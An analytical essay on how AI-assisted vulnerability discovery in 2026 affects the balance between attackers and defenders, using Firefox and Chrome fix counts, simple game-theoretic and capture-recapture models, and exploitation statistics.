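The first row uses Herr and colleagues' estimate of how often two people reported the same flaw in 2017. By this calculation, a model that finds three-quarters of all flaws still leaves attackers better off than they were in 2017. Attackers return to their 2017 position only when both sides find about 87% of flaws.

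Defenders would do better if attackers used the same model, because two copies that rank the same files and start with the most promising will probably report many of the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 75 flaws and 95% of the attackers' finds are also on the defenders' list. Attackers then have about 4 flaws to themselves, instead of the 19 they would have if the finds were random. They could reduce the overlap by using a different model or concentrating on the files ranked last. With fuzzing, they could look up which functions had no harness, but a model that reads everything leaves no such list of gaps.

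Nobody knows what share of the serious flaws Mythos Preview found in the code it searched. The share may be high, because most of that code had never had a careful security review, and many serious flaws are easy to recognize once somebody looks in the right place. Flaws that depend on precise timing, or on subtle mistakes in the design of an encryption protocol, may be harder to recognize. If the model found 75% of the serious flaws, later models could find at most a third as many as it did among the flaws that were already there. A later model that found more would disprove the 75% estimate.

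Dense searching also makes security worse during the transition before improving it in the long run. Each time defenders find an old flaw, they release a patch, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw on machines that haven't installed it yet. Flaws caught before release don't create this problem.

### Software that nobody can patch

Schneier agrees that defenders will probably win eventually, but he thinks the outcome will differ greatly between kinds of software. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and Barath Raghavan sort systems by how easily their owners can confirm a flaw and patch it. Flaws in phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to confirm and patch, so defenders should gain there first.

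Flaws in a connected refrigerator or an industrial controller are easy to find and confirm but hard or impossible to patch, so the essay recommends putting such devices behind a strict, regularly updated firewall. Large cloud systems combine thousands of services that run at once, so a flaw that looks real in the code may be difficult to reproduce. For these systems, the essay recommends giving each component only the access it needs, which limits the damage even if nobody ever confirms the flaw.

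Schneier and Raghavan expect perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before continuous patching becomes normal. That seems optimistic for equipment that stays in use for decades. Schneier and Lie add in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models work best on code like the popular open-source programs they were trained on. Mythos may therefore do poorly on medical devices and control systems unless someone who knows the field guides it. Project Glasswing mostly gave early access to makers of widely used software, so an attacker with specialist knowledge might get more out of a similar model than the defenders of such equipment do. The project's June expansion added organizations in power, water and healthcare, which partly answers this objection.

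New code may fare very differently. Schneier's essay on instant software describes programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or company, who may delete them soon after. Outsiders usually have no copy to search for flaws. Any flaw disappears when the program is deleted, and an exploit for one program won't work on millions of others. If AI also learned to write code without flaws that are easy to find, defenders would gain a great deal.

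Schneier concedes that AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities at the time. He expects many instant programs to stay on networks for years, or to end up in shared libraries where attackers can study them. He is less confident in AI's ability to patch flaws than in its ability to find them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the whole system. AI may never be used to patch old software that has no development team. His fallback is AI that inspects incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.

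### What a finding costs

Pesoli and colleagues doubt that counting discoveries is the right way to predict who gains. They use "bugonomics" to mean the study of what each step costs, from suspecting a bug to accepting a fix. A project has to generate reports, check them, assess their severity, prepare patches and tests, and have maintainers review and ship the result. AI has made generating reports very cheap. The OpenBSD search cost at most about $400 to $800 per finding, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48.

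The early Firefox search gives a rough idea of what it costs to check reports. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6. All of them described real bugs, but only 22 were vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to check about five reports for each vulnerability. If an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. That is roughly $250 to $2,500 per vulnerability, not including the cost of writing and shipping a patch. The hours and wages are assumptions, but they make it plausible that checking costs at least as much as searching.

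Attackers also have much work to do to turn an easily found bug into a finished attack. In 2024 a broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into Chrome. Those prices were for a secret, reliable attack that works on current devices, not a list of suspected bugs. Pesoli and colleagues say that fuzzing and other automated tools similarly made some bugs easier to find without making finished attacks cheap.

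They add that attackers choose the easiest route that works. Verizon found that attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 20% of the breaches it studied for its 2025 report, through stolen or abused passwords in 22% and through phishing in 16%. Making flaws easier to find need not make attackers proportionally more successful, since many of them weren't using new flaws.

This is a useful correction to predictions of disaster, but attackers can substitute in either direction. Those who relied on stolen passwords because exploits were expensive may switch to exploits when they become cheap. The most expensive targets are also unrepresentative, since breaking into an office router without updates requires nothing like a $5 million exploit. The analysis is strongest on the shift of work toward checking and repair, but that shift is bad for volunteers. A plausible report can take up a maintainer's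 evening even if it is wrong, while the company that depends on the software pays nothing for that work.

### When attackers give up

These arguments leave open how attackers would respond to better defense. Majumdar and Chavan examine this in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026). A Stackelberg model is a game in which one player moves first and the other reacts. Here the defender decides how much to invest in finding and fixing flaws, and the attacker sees that choice before deciding how hard to search.

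Consider one flaw that neither side has found. Defenders find and remove it at rate *m*. An attacker who puts in effort *x* finds it at rate *rx*, where *r* measures how productive the search is, and therefore gets there first with probability *rx*/(*rx* + *m*). After a successful attack, the defender repairs the damage at rate *n*, so the attacker keeps access for an average time of 1/*n*. Access is worth *v* per unit of time, and each unit of effort costs *c*. The attacker's expected profit is

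(*v*/*n*) × *rx*/(*rx* + *m*) − *cx*.

The first small amount of effort brings in about *vr*/(*mn*) for each unit spent. If that is no more than *c*, searching doesn't pay at all, and further effort would earn even less. So the attacker stops when

*m* × *n* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

The threshold depends on the product of the two rates, so a defender can reach it by finding flaws faster, repairing damage faster, or both.

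For example, if access earns the attacker $40,000 a month, a unit of effort costs $10,000, and *r* is 1, the threshold is 4. If defenders would take a month on average to find the flaw and another month to repair the damage, *m* and *n* are both 1. An attacker who puts in one unit of effort then has a 50% chance of finding the flaw first, which is worth $20,000 and leaves a profit of $10,000. Half a unit would leave about $8,300 and two units about $6,700, so one unit is best. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

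| Defenders' discovery rate *m* | Repair rate *n* | *m* × *n* | Attacker's best effort | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

When defenders improve from 0.25 to 1, the attacker searches harder. A little effort won most of the time against a very weak defense, but a stronger one takes more effort to beat. The attacker's chance of success still falls throughout. More searching by attackers is therefore poor evidence that defenders are losing, since it could be a response to better defense.

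AI raises *r*. If the attacker's search becomes ten times as productive, the threshold rises from 4 to 40. A defender who had just reached the old threshold stays safe if *m* also increases tenfold. But *m* covers both finding and removing the flaw, so slow repairs may limit its increase to fivefold. In that case, the attacker starts searching again and has a 29% chance of getting in. Cheaper exploit writing has a similar effect because it lowers *c*.

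Deterrence may also cost more than it saves. In one case Majumdar and Chavan calculate, the cheapest policy for the defender, counting both investment and losses, leaves the attacker a one-in-three chance of succeeding. A software company that considers only its own costs may stop investing even earlier, because its customers bear much of the loss.

Majumdar and Chavan designed the model for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, and chose their numbers for illustration. The model also applies reasonably well to ordinary software, because both involve a race to find a weakness. But it considers only one flaw and one attacker at a time. A flaw in a widely used program is worth far more than $40,000 a month to someone who can use it against thousands of companies, and a government may search whatever the cost. For a device that nobody can patch, both of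 the defender's rates are close to zero, so better searching alone would not bring the device near the threshold.

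## April to December 2026: Are defenders running down the stock of flaws?

In 2026 Mozilla and Microsoft each fixed more flaws in one month than they used to fix in a year, so the stock of old flaws in their programs has almost certainly shrunk. The evidence on how many flaws remain undiscovered is indirect. Many volunteer projects have fixed far fewer flaws than people have reported to them.

### The Firefox record

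Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, which included 22 security flaws, over two weeks in early 2026, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). After fixing those flaws, Mozilla built its own system to search for flaws on top of its fuzzing machines.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that earlier audits with language models had raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. In the new system, each copy of a model searches one file on its own virtual machine. Mozilla tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. The model has to run the test case, so most wrong guesses never reach a developer. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and could easily switch to Mythos Preview once it had access.

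In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw. It doesn't mean anyone has written an exploit. An attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to take over a computer.

Some of the flaws Mozilla fixed that spring were very old. One had been there for 20 years, in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. In another, a web page table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a counter. Fuzzers had missed it for years, much as they missed the FFmpeg flaw involving 65,000 slices.

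Willison (2026) gives the monthly totals from Mozilla's chart, which covers flaws of every severity from every source:

| Month | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

The 423 flaws fixed in April included the 271 from Mythos Preview and 41 that outsiders had reported. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. The older methods accounted for about 37 fixes, more than all sources combined in an average month of 2025. Some of April's spike may therefore be due to extra attention to security.

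From February to April, Mozilla fixed about 500 more flaws than it would have at the 2025 rate, or nearly two years' worth of extra fixes at that rate. Developers are very unlikely to have added that many extra flaws in three months, so the stock in Firefox must have fallen. But removing 500 flaws would transform the browser's security if it had 700 to begin with, and would hardly matter if it had 10,000. In May, Mozilla said there were still more flaws to find.

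### Have the finds started to fall?

If Firefox were running out of flaws, the same search should find fewer each month. The public record after April doesn't clearly show such a decline. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 150 fixed more, including 271 found by Mythos Preview, but the two releases cover different lengths of time. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) reports that Firefox now releases a new version every two weeks.

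Mozilla released Firefox 158 on October 13. If it fixed as many flaws as Firefox 159, October's total was about 334, a fifth below April's. Firefox 159 alone fixed nearly eight times as many flaws as Mozilla fixed in an average month of 2025. So Mozilla may have been finding somewhat fewer flaws in October than in April, but it was still finding far more than in 2025.

Mozilla also changed how it counts bugs. It used to group the memory errors that its own staff found under a few entries in the public CVE list. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each bug now gets its own advisory, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

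The number of CVE entries could therefore rise while finds are falling. Antipov (2026), in *Firefox получил огромный пакет безопасности*, reported nearly 30 high-severity flaws in a Firefox update in mid-September. Firefox 159 had 108 six weeks later. The new rule may explain much of that jump. Counting flaws per release has the opposite problem, because more frequent releases mean fewer flaws in each.

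The mix of severities has hardly changed. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 flaws in April as high severity and 65% of the 167 in October. If the search had been using up the serious flaws first, the later share should have been lower. This is only weak evidence, because the April figure covers flaws found by one model and the October figure covers flaws from all sources.

Stronger models make the trend harder to interpret. By early November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits an OpenAI researcher with reporting at least six flaws.

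Those 81 are a little under half of the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found. That would fit the hopeful case in which each new model finds half as many flaws as the last. However, the two searches probably differed in effort, and Mozilla's own search continued in the meantime. A fairer test would be to run Mythos Preview again, for the same number of hours, on files that haven't changed since April. If it found 20 flaws where it once found 200, the stock of flaws it can find would be nearly gone, even if a newer model could find more.

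### What the fixes cost Mozilla

Security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI has arrived in time for engineers to fix the flaws before attackers use them.

The number of fixes has grown much faster than the effort. October's fixes were between 8 and 16 times the 2025 monthly average, depending on Firefox 158, while the share of effort rose 2.7 times. If the team is about the same size, each fix takes between a sixth and a third of the work it used to. Better reports probably explain part of this, since Mozilla's system supplies a test case with each bug and OpenAI sent suggested fixes with its 81 flaws.

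Firefox's engineers could still fix less than four times as many security flaws as they do now, even if they did nothing else. Another twentyfold jump like the one in April would exceed that limit unless each fix again came to require much less work. Mozilla also had more than 100 people to contribute code to the spring effort, which very few open-source projects could match.

Other large companies have had a similar year. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June, and *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in the browser.

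### Comparing AI with a fuzzer on V8

Chrome provides better evidence on how many flaws remain, because Google searches the same code with two very different tools. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. The comparison covers their results on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Google had built Fuzzilli specifically for engines like V8, so this was a hard test for the AI.

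Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz.

The winner depends on which reports count:

| April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
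| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports were about configuration problems with little effect on security, which is why it falls behind in the second row. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were probably duplicates that ClusterFuzz didn't recognize because the program had crashed in a slightly different place. When developers fixed the original bug, the duplicate stopped crashing too, and ClusterFuzz closed it although nobody had worked on it. Groß therefore relies on the last row, where the two systems are nearly tied. He doesn't compare costs, because Google hasn't tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

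In the bug tracker, the flaws found by Fuzzilli and Big Sleep overlapped by 25%. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Fuzzilli may find a flaw within hours and a developer may fix it the same day, before Big Sleep can report it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the potential overlap was about 60%.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides starts to help defenders once the overlap passes one half. One of the two estimates is below one half and the other is above it. Both describe two searchers working for defenders, so they show only what the overlap might be if attackers used one method and defenders the other.

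### Estimating the flaws that neither found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws in code that has been searched twice.

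Suppose Fuzzilli found 25% of the vulnerabilities that Big Sleep found. If Big Sleep's finds are a fair sample of all the vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli found 25% of those too. Its 37 finds are then a quarter of the total, so there were 148 vulnerabilities. The two searchers found about 71 different ones between them, which leaves 77 that neither found. In general, if the searchers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

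*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The answer depends on whether the overlap is a share of Big Sleep's finds, of Fuzzilli's finds, or of all the different vulnerabilities that either tool found. The table shows the result of each reading for both overlap figures.

| Overlap as a share of | Found by neither, if the overlap is 25% | Found by neither, if the overlap is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All the different vulnerabilities found | 36 | 3 |
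| Big Sleep's 45 | 77 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 107 | 15 |

So the two searchers may have missed anywhere from 3 vulnerabilities to more than 100. The estimate depends more on the choice between 25% and 60% than on the choice of reading. Because the numbers are small, chance alone could also move the estimated total of 148 by about 60 in either direction.

These estimates mostly concern new code, because that is what both systems search. In the earlier illustration, they are closer to λ, the flaws that developers add, than to the old stock. Between 6 and 18 vulnerabilities a month get past both systems if the overlap is 25%, and fewer than three if it is 60%.

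Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searchers find flaws independently. Real flaws differ, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, for which the chance is 5%. Each searcher finds 55 flaws on average, with about 25 in common, so the formula gives a total of 120 instead of 200.

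Now suppose that half of the 200 flaws are easy for the fuzzer and hard for the AI, and the other half are the reverse. Each searcher again finds 55, but they have only 5 in common, so the formula gives 605. V8 probably has some flaws of each kind. Groß concludes that many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, and he recommends that companies use both. His conclusion suggests that the larger estimates in the table may be too high.

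The estimates are also uncertain because the totals of 45 and 37 leave out duplicates. A vulnerability that both searchers found might appear under only one of them. If all 82 vulnerabilities are different and both searchers found the same quarter of them, the formula gives about 40 that neither found, which is near the lower end of the estimates for a 25% overlap.

Some flaws fall outside the estimate because neither searcher had a real chance of finding them on its own. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, the winner of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes seven flaws in a test set that the team's AI agents and fuzzer found only by working together. The agents could build valid files, and the fuzzer could try millions of variations.

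Logic bugs, such as a login page that lets anyone in, are probably a larger gap, because they rarely cause a visible fault. Both searchers on V8 send what they find through ClusterFuzz, which is designed to sort crashes, so the comparison may miss many logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Many logic bugs may therefore turn up once people start looking for them.

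### What different models find

In a test by the security vendor Echo, three AI models found almost no flaws in common. This contradicts the assumption, in the previous section's hopeful case for dense searching, that attackers and defenders with similar models would find mostly the same flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI on identical copies of three open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks.

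The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behavior and code that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 separate issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Those numbers are almost exactly what chance would produce. If there were 288 issues and each model found a random sixth of them, 100 would appear in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one or two in all three. No model would find the remaining 167 or so. If an attacker used a different model from the defenders, the defenders' model would have missed about five in six of the issues the attacker found.

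That estimate may be too high, because Echo counted potential issues rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. Different models are unlikely to make the same mistake, so any false alarms that got through the checks would lower the overlap and raise the estimated total. A single model might also find different issues each time it searches. If so, the low overlap would mean only that one pass isn't enough, and defenders could find many of the issues it missed by running the same model again.

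Work at Arizona State University on the Linux kernel also suggests that a first search can miss most of the flaws that could be found. Better workflows raised the number found from about 300 to about 1,000, so the first search had found at most about 30% of the findable flaws. A maintainer who saw new finds stop near 300 might have thought that few flaws remained.

Kernel developers fixed 530 of syzbot's bugs in the first eight months of 2024. At that rate, fixing another thousand would take them about 15 months, even if syzbot found nothing new in the meantime.

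These results make it unlikely that one thorough scan has found most of the serious flaws in a large program, but they don't suggest that the supply is endless. If each scan finds a random sixth of the flaws, four scans find about half and 13 find about 90%, provided that somebody fixes them and developers don't add more. Defenders could afford that many scans if each costs a few thousand dollars. Flaws that are hard to find would take more scans, since each scan has much less than a one-in-six chance of finding them.

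### Found but not fixed

In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the French technology site Clubic (November 2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities recorded across the software industry in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, although the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited has stayed near 1.4%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws found.

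This total is a poor measure of the stock of flaws. A newly recorded vulnerability is usually an old flaw that somebody has just found, so a high count could mean software is getting safer. Changes in how companies count flaws can also greatly affect the total. Under Mozilla's new rule, each of the 316 bugs that shared three CVE entries in Firefox 150 would have had its own entry. Some other companies create no entries for flaws their own staff find.

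Counts of fixes are a better guide to defenders' progress. In May, Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) described near-record numbers of fixes or faster releases at Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle. The same site's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

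A company with paid engineers and control of its own code can evidently raise its rate of fixes many times over, which is good evidence against a low, fixed cap on repairs at such companies. The higher rate doesn't show that they are keeping up, because they don't publish how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed.

Anthropic does publish such a record for the flaws its models find in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported VulnCheck's critical review of this record. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about one in 23 had a recorded fix.

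The true share is probably higher, since maintainers don't announce every fix. But even if there were five times as many fixes, nearly four in five flaws would still be unfixed. In Faghani's model, these flaws have moved from the undiscovered group to the known but unfixed one, and the total stock has hardly changed.

Reporting a flaw without fixing it still has some value, because maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first and users can sometimes switch off the affected feature. But an attacker can find the same flaw with another model before maintainers fix it. For these projects, Anthropic could do more good by paying people to check and write patches than by sending another thousand reports.

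### Fixed but not installed

Automatic updates can deliver Firefox's fixes to users quickly, and Mozilla keeps reports of fixed flaws private until most users have updated.

However, the changed code is public. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use Firefox patches to attack older versions. The faster release cycle reduces this danger. A fix that has to wait for the next regular release waits about one week on average when releases are two weeks apart, and two weeks when they are four weeks apart.

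Many organizations have a harder choice, because an update can break the systems they depend on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned at the DealBook conference in November that AI-found bugs would lead to more outages, according to *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches* that companies are installing urgent patches without testing them, and that much critical infrastructure, such as internet-connected cooling systems and industrial controllers, cannot be patched at all.

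If hurried patches cause enough outages, administrators may go back to waiting before they install them, and the delay between a fix's release and its installation will grow. Old versions are also becoming easier to attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user extra rights. A device maker that ships an old kernel gets no protection from a fix that exists only in the newest one.

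How much defenders have reduced the stock therefore depends on the software. Hundreds of flaws are gone from the newest version of Firefox. In the open-source projects on Anthropic's ledger, people have found thousands of flaws and fixed few of them. In an industrial controller that nobody can update, every flaw is still there, and AI has only made them easier to find.

### Flaws in new code

The stock can also grow again if developers add flaws faster than before, which may happen because AI lets them write much more code. Scanning new code can catch some of these flaws before release. Mozilla planned in May to have its system check each change as developers submit it, and Google already does this for V8.

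The V8 estimates give a rough idea of how much extra code such scanning can offset. In the middle reading with a 25% overlap, there were 148 vulnerabilities, of which the fuzzer alone would have missed 111. The fuzzer and Big Sleep together missed 77. With both tools, developers could therefore write about 1.4 times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, before the number missed rose back to 111.

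Across the three readings, the break-even point is 1.3 to 1.8 times as much code if the overlap is 25%, and 2.5 to 6 times if it is 60%. A team that used AI to write ten times as much code would end up with more undiscovered flaws in every case, unless the AI also made fewer mistakes per line or the team scanned the code more thoroughly. A team that used AI to write code but not to check it would break even only if it wrote no more code than before.

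## May to December 2026: Have attackers gained in the meantime?

If AI gives attackers a temporary advantage, they should succeed more often while defenders are still adapting. In April 2026, Francis deSouza, who heads security products at Google Cloud, predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but called the transition "a critical window of risk" (deSouza 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

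By December, attackers were clearly using AI more, but far fewer attacks are known to have exploited flaws the attackers had found with AI. Only those attacks provide direct evidence about how AI compares with fuzzing.

### The first zero-day developed with AI

On May 11, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Several prominent cybercrime groups were planning together to use it against many victims at once.

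The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second login check after the password. To use the flaw, the criminals would still have had to steal or buy valid passwords.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. The type of flaw is also consistent with AI having found it. A developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the code's own rule. Fuzzers miss logic errors like this one, but a language model reading the code could notice the contradiction.

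Google discovered the exploit before the planned attack and told the tool's developers, who issued a patch. Google says only that this "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals had also made errors that probably hindered them, so the attack may not have been reliable even though the zero-day was real.

No comparable case is on record from the early years of fuzzing, partly because attackers run fuzzers on their own machines. Many attackers who use AI instead send their prompts to an AI company, which can read them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group pose as security experts to get help finding flaws in router software. Another group, APT45, which researchers link to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and test exploits for them. AI companies can't see the prompts when attackers download an open-weight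 model, which anybody can do, and run it on their own computers, so the known cases are a minimum.

### A smaller share of a longer list

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to have been exploited, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities rose 45%. The exploited share fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the study, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

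A falling share is compatible with more exploitation. Suppose people published 24,000 vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025. VulnCheck's percentages then give these figures:

| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 24,000 | 34,800 |
| Newly exploited vulnerabilities | 450 | 495 |
| Exploited share | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Attackers use 45 more flaws, but the share of published flaws they use drops by a quarter because defenders are publishing far more, including many that attackers would never have wanted.

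The number of exploited flaws can rise sharply even if their share of all published flaws stays steady. If VulnCheck's mid-November figure of about 1.4% applies to all of the 100,000 vulnerabilities published by then, attackers had used about 1,400 of them, and the monthly number of newly exploited flaws had more than doubled since June. This estimate is rough because the 1.4% may not fully cover the flaws published in the autumn.

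Neither the share nor the count measures the number of attacks. A flaw adds one to VulnCheck's list whether a spy uses it once against one ministry or criminals use it against 10,000 companies.

VulnCheck also identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic's public ledger had led to 126 published vulnerabilities by then, and attackers had exploited one of them.

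These low rates show that, at least by June, defenders had not given attackers an unusually useful list of flaws to exploit by finding thousands with AI and publishing them. Garrity thinks giving defenders the best models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers exploit it first.

But the 1.3% mostly covers flaws that defenders found. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it, and an investigator who discovers the attack can seldom tell how the attacker found the flaw. The criminals' exploit from May was an exception because the script contained clues. So we can't tell from VulnCheck's figures how many new flaws attackers were finding with AI.

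### Why the evidence arrives late

A flaw appears on a list like VulnCheck's only after a victim notices the attack, somebody works out which flaw the attacker used, and one of them makes that public. In the first half of 2026, exploited vulnerabilities reached VulnCheck's list a median of 80 days after publication.

Suppose people publish flaws at a steady rate for six months, and half of the flaws that will ever reach the list do so within 80 days of publication, half of the rest within another 80, and so on. On the last day, the list contains only about half of the flaws from that period that it eventually will. The exploited share of recent flaws is therefore too low at first, and the error grows when publication speeds up, because a larger share of the flaws are new.

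This delay matters even more for AI because the large search programs had barely started. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI started their own programs in May, so most of VulnCheck's six months came before any of them.

The 80-day median was down from 120 days in 2025. Faster exploitation could explain the drop, but some of it may come from the large increase in new flaws. When more of the flaws available to attackers are only weeks old, more of the ones they exploit will be too, even if attackers work no faster. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that reached its list within 31 days of publication, almost the same as its counts of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The Next Web treats these periods as comparable. If they are, very quick exploitation had not increased by June.

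Zero-days take even longer to count, because attackers try to keep the flaws secret. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its yearly totals may change as investigators discover past incidents. A count of the zero-days used in autumn 2026 will not be reliable until well into 2027.

### Google's count to August

Google's September report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, extends the data by two months. In it, Google Threat Intelligence Group compared the number of disclosed vulnerabilities with the number that attackers exploited. Greig (2026) explains in *Google*, an article for The Record, that the report counts distinct vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack within the period. There were 141 such vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

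That is about 18 a month, up two-thirds from 11. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably from a different baseline, such as the same eight months of 2025. By either figure, exploitation grew by much more than VulnCheck's 10%.

The two counts can both be right. VulnCheck's list is nearly five times as long for each month and includes old flaws when evidence of an attack first appears, while Google's count concentrates on recent flaws. Google's count would therefore rise faster if attackers were using new flaws more quickly but old ones much as before. Google's count also includes July and August, when publication was at its highest.

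Google attributes the increase to the fast use of dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" found by attackers. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program, or read a patch, than to search for new flaws.

Google's earlier count of 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025 gives a rough idea of how large this change could be. If all 90 are among the 127 exploited vulnerabilities, attackers first used the other 37 after a patch was available, or about 25 per eight months. If zero-days continued at the 2025 rate, they account for 60 of the 141 in 2026, which leaves 81. The number of flaws first exploited after a patch was available would then have more than tripled. This estimate assumes that Google used the same definitions in both counts and that the rate of zero-days did not increase.

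Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that flaws found with AI were also more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. One possible reason is that people tell models to look for such flaws. These flaws are more attractive to attackers until they are patched.

### PHP2Shell and "Black October"

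In late October, people began calling the month "Black October" after a run of critical vulnerabilities. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Together, the flaws could let a stranger take over a server without a password.

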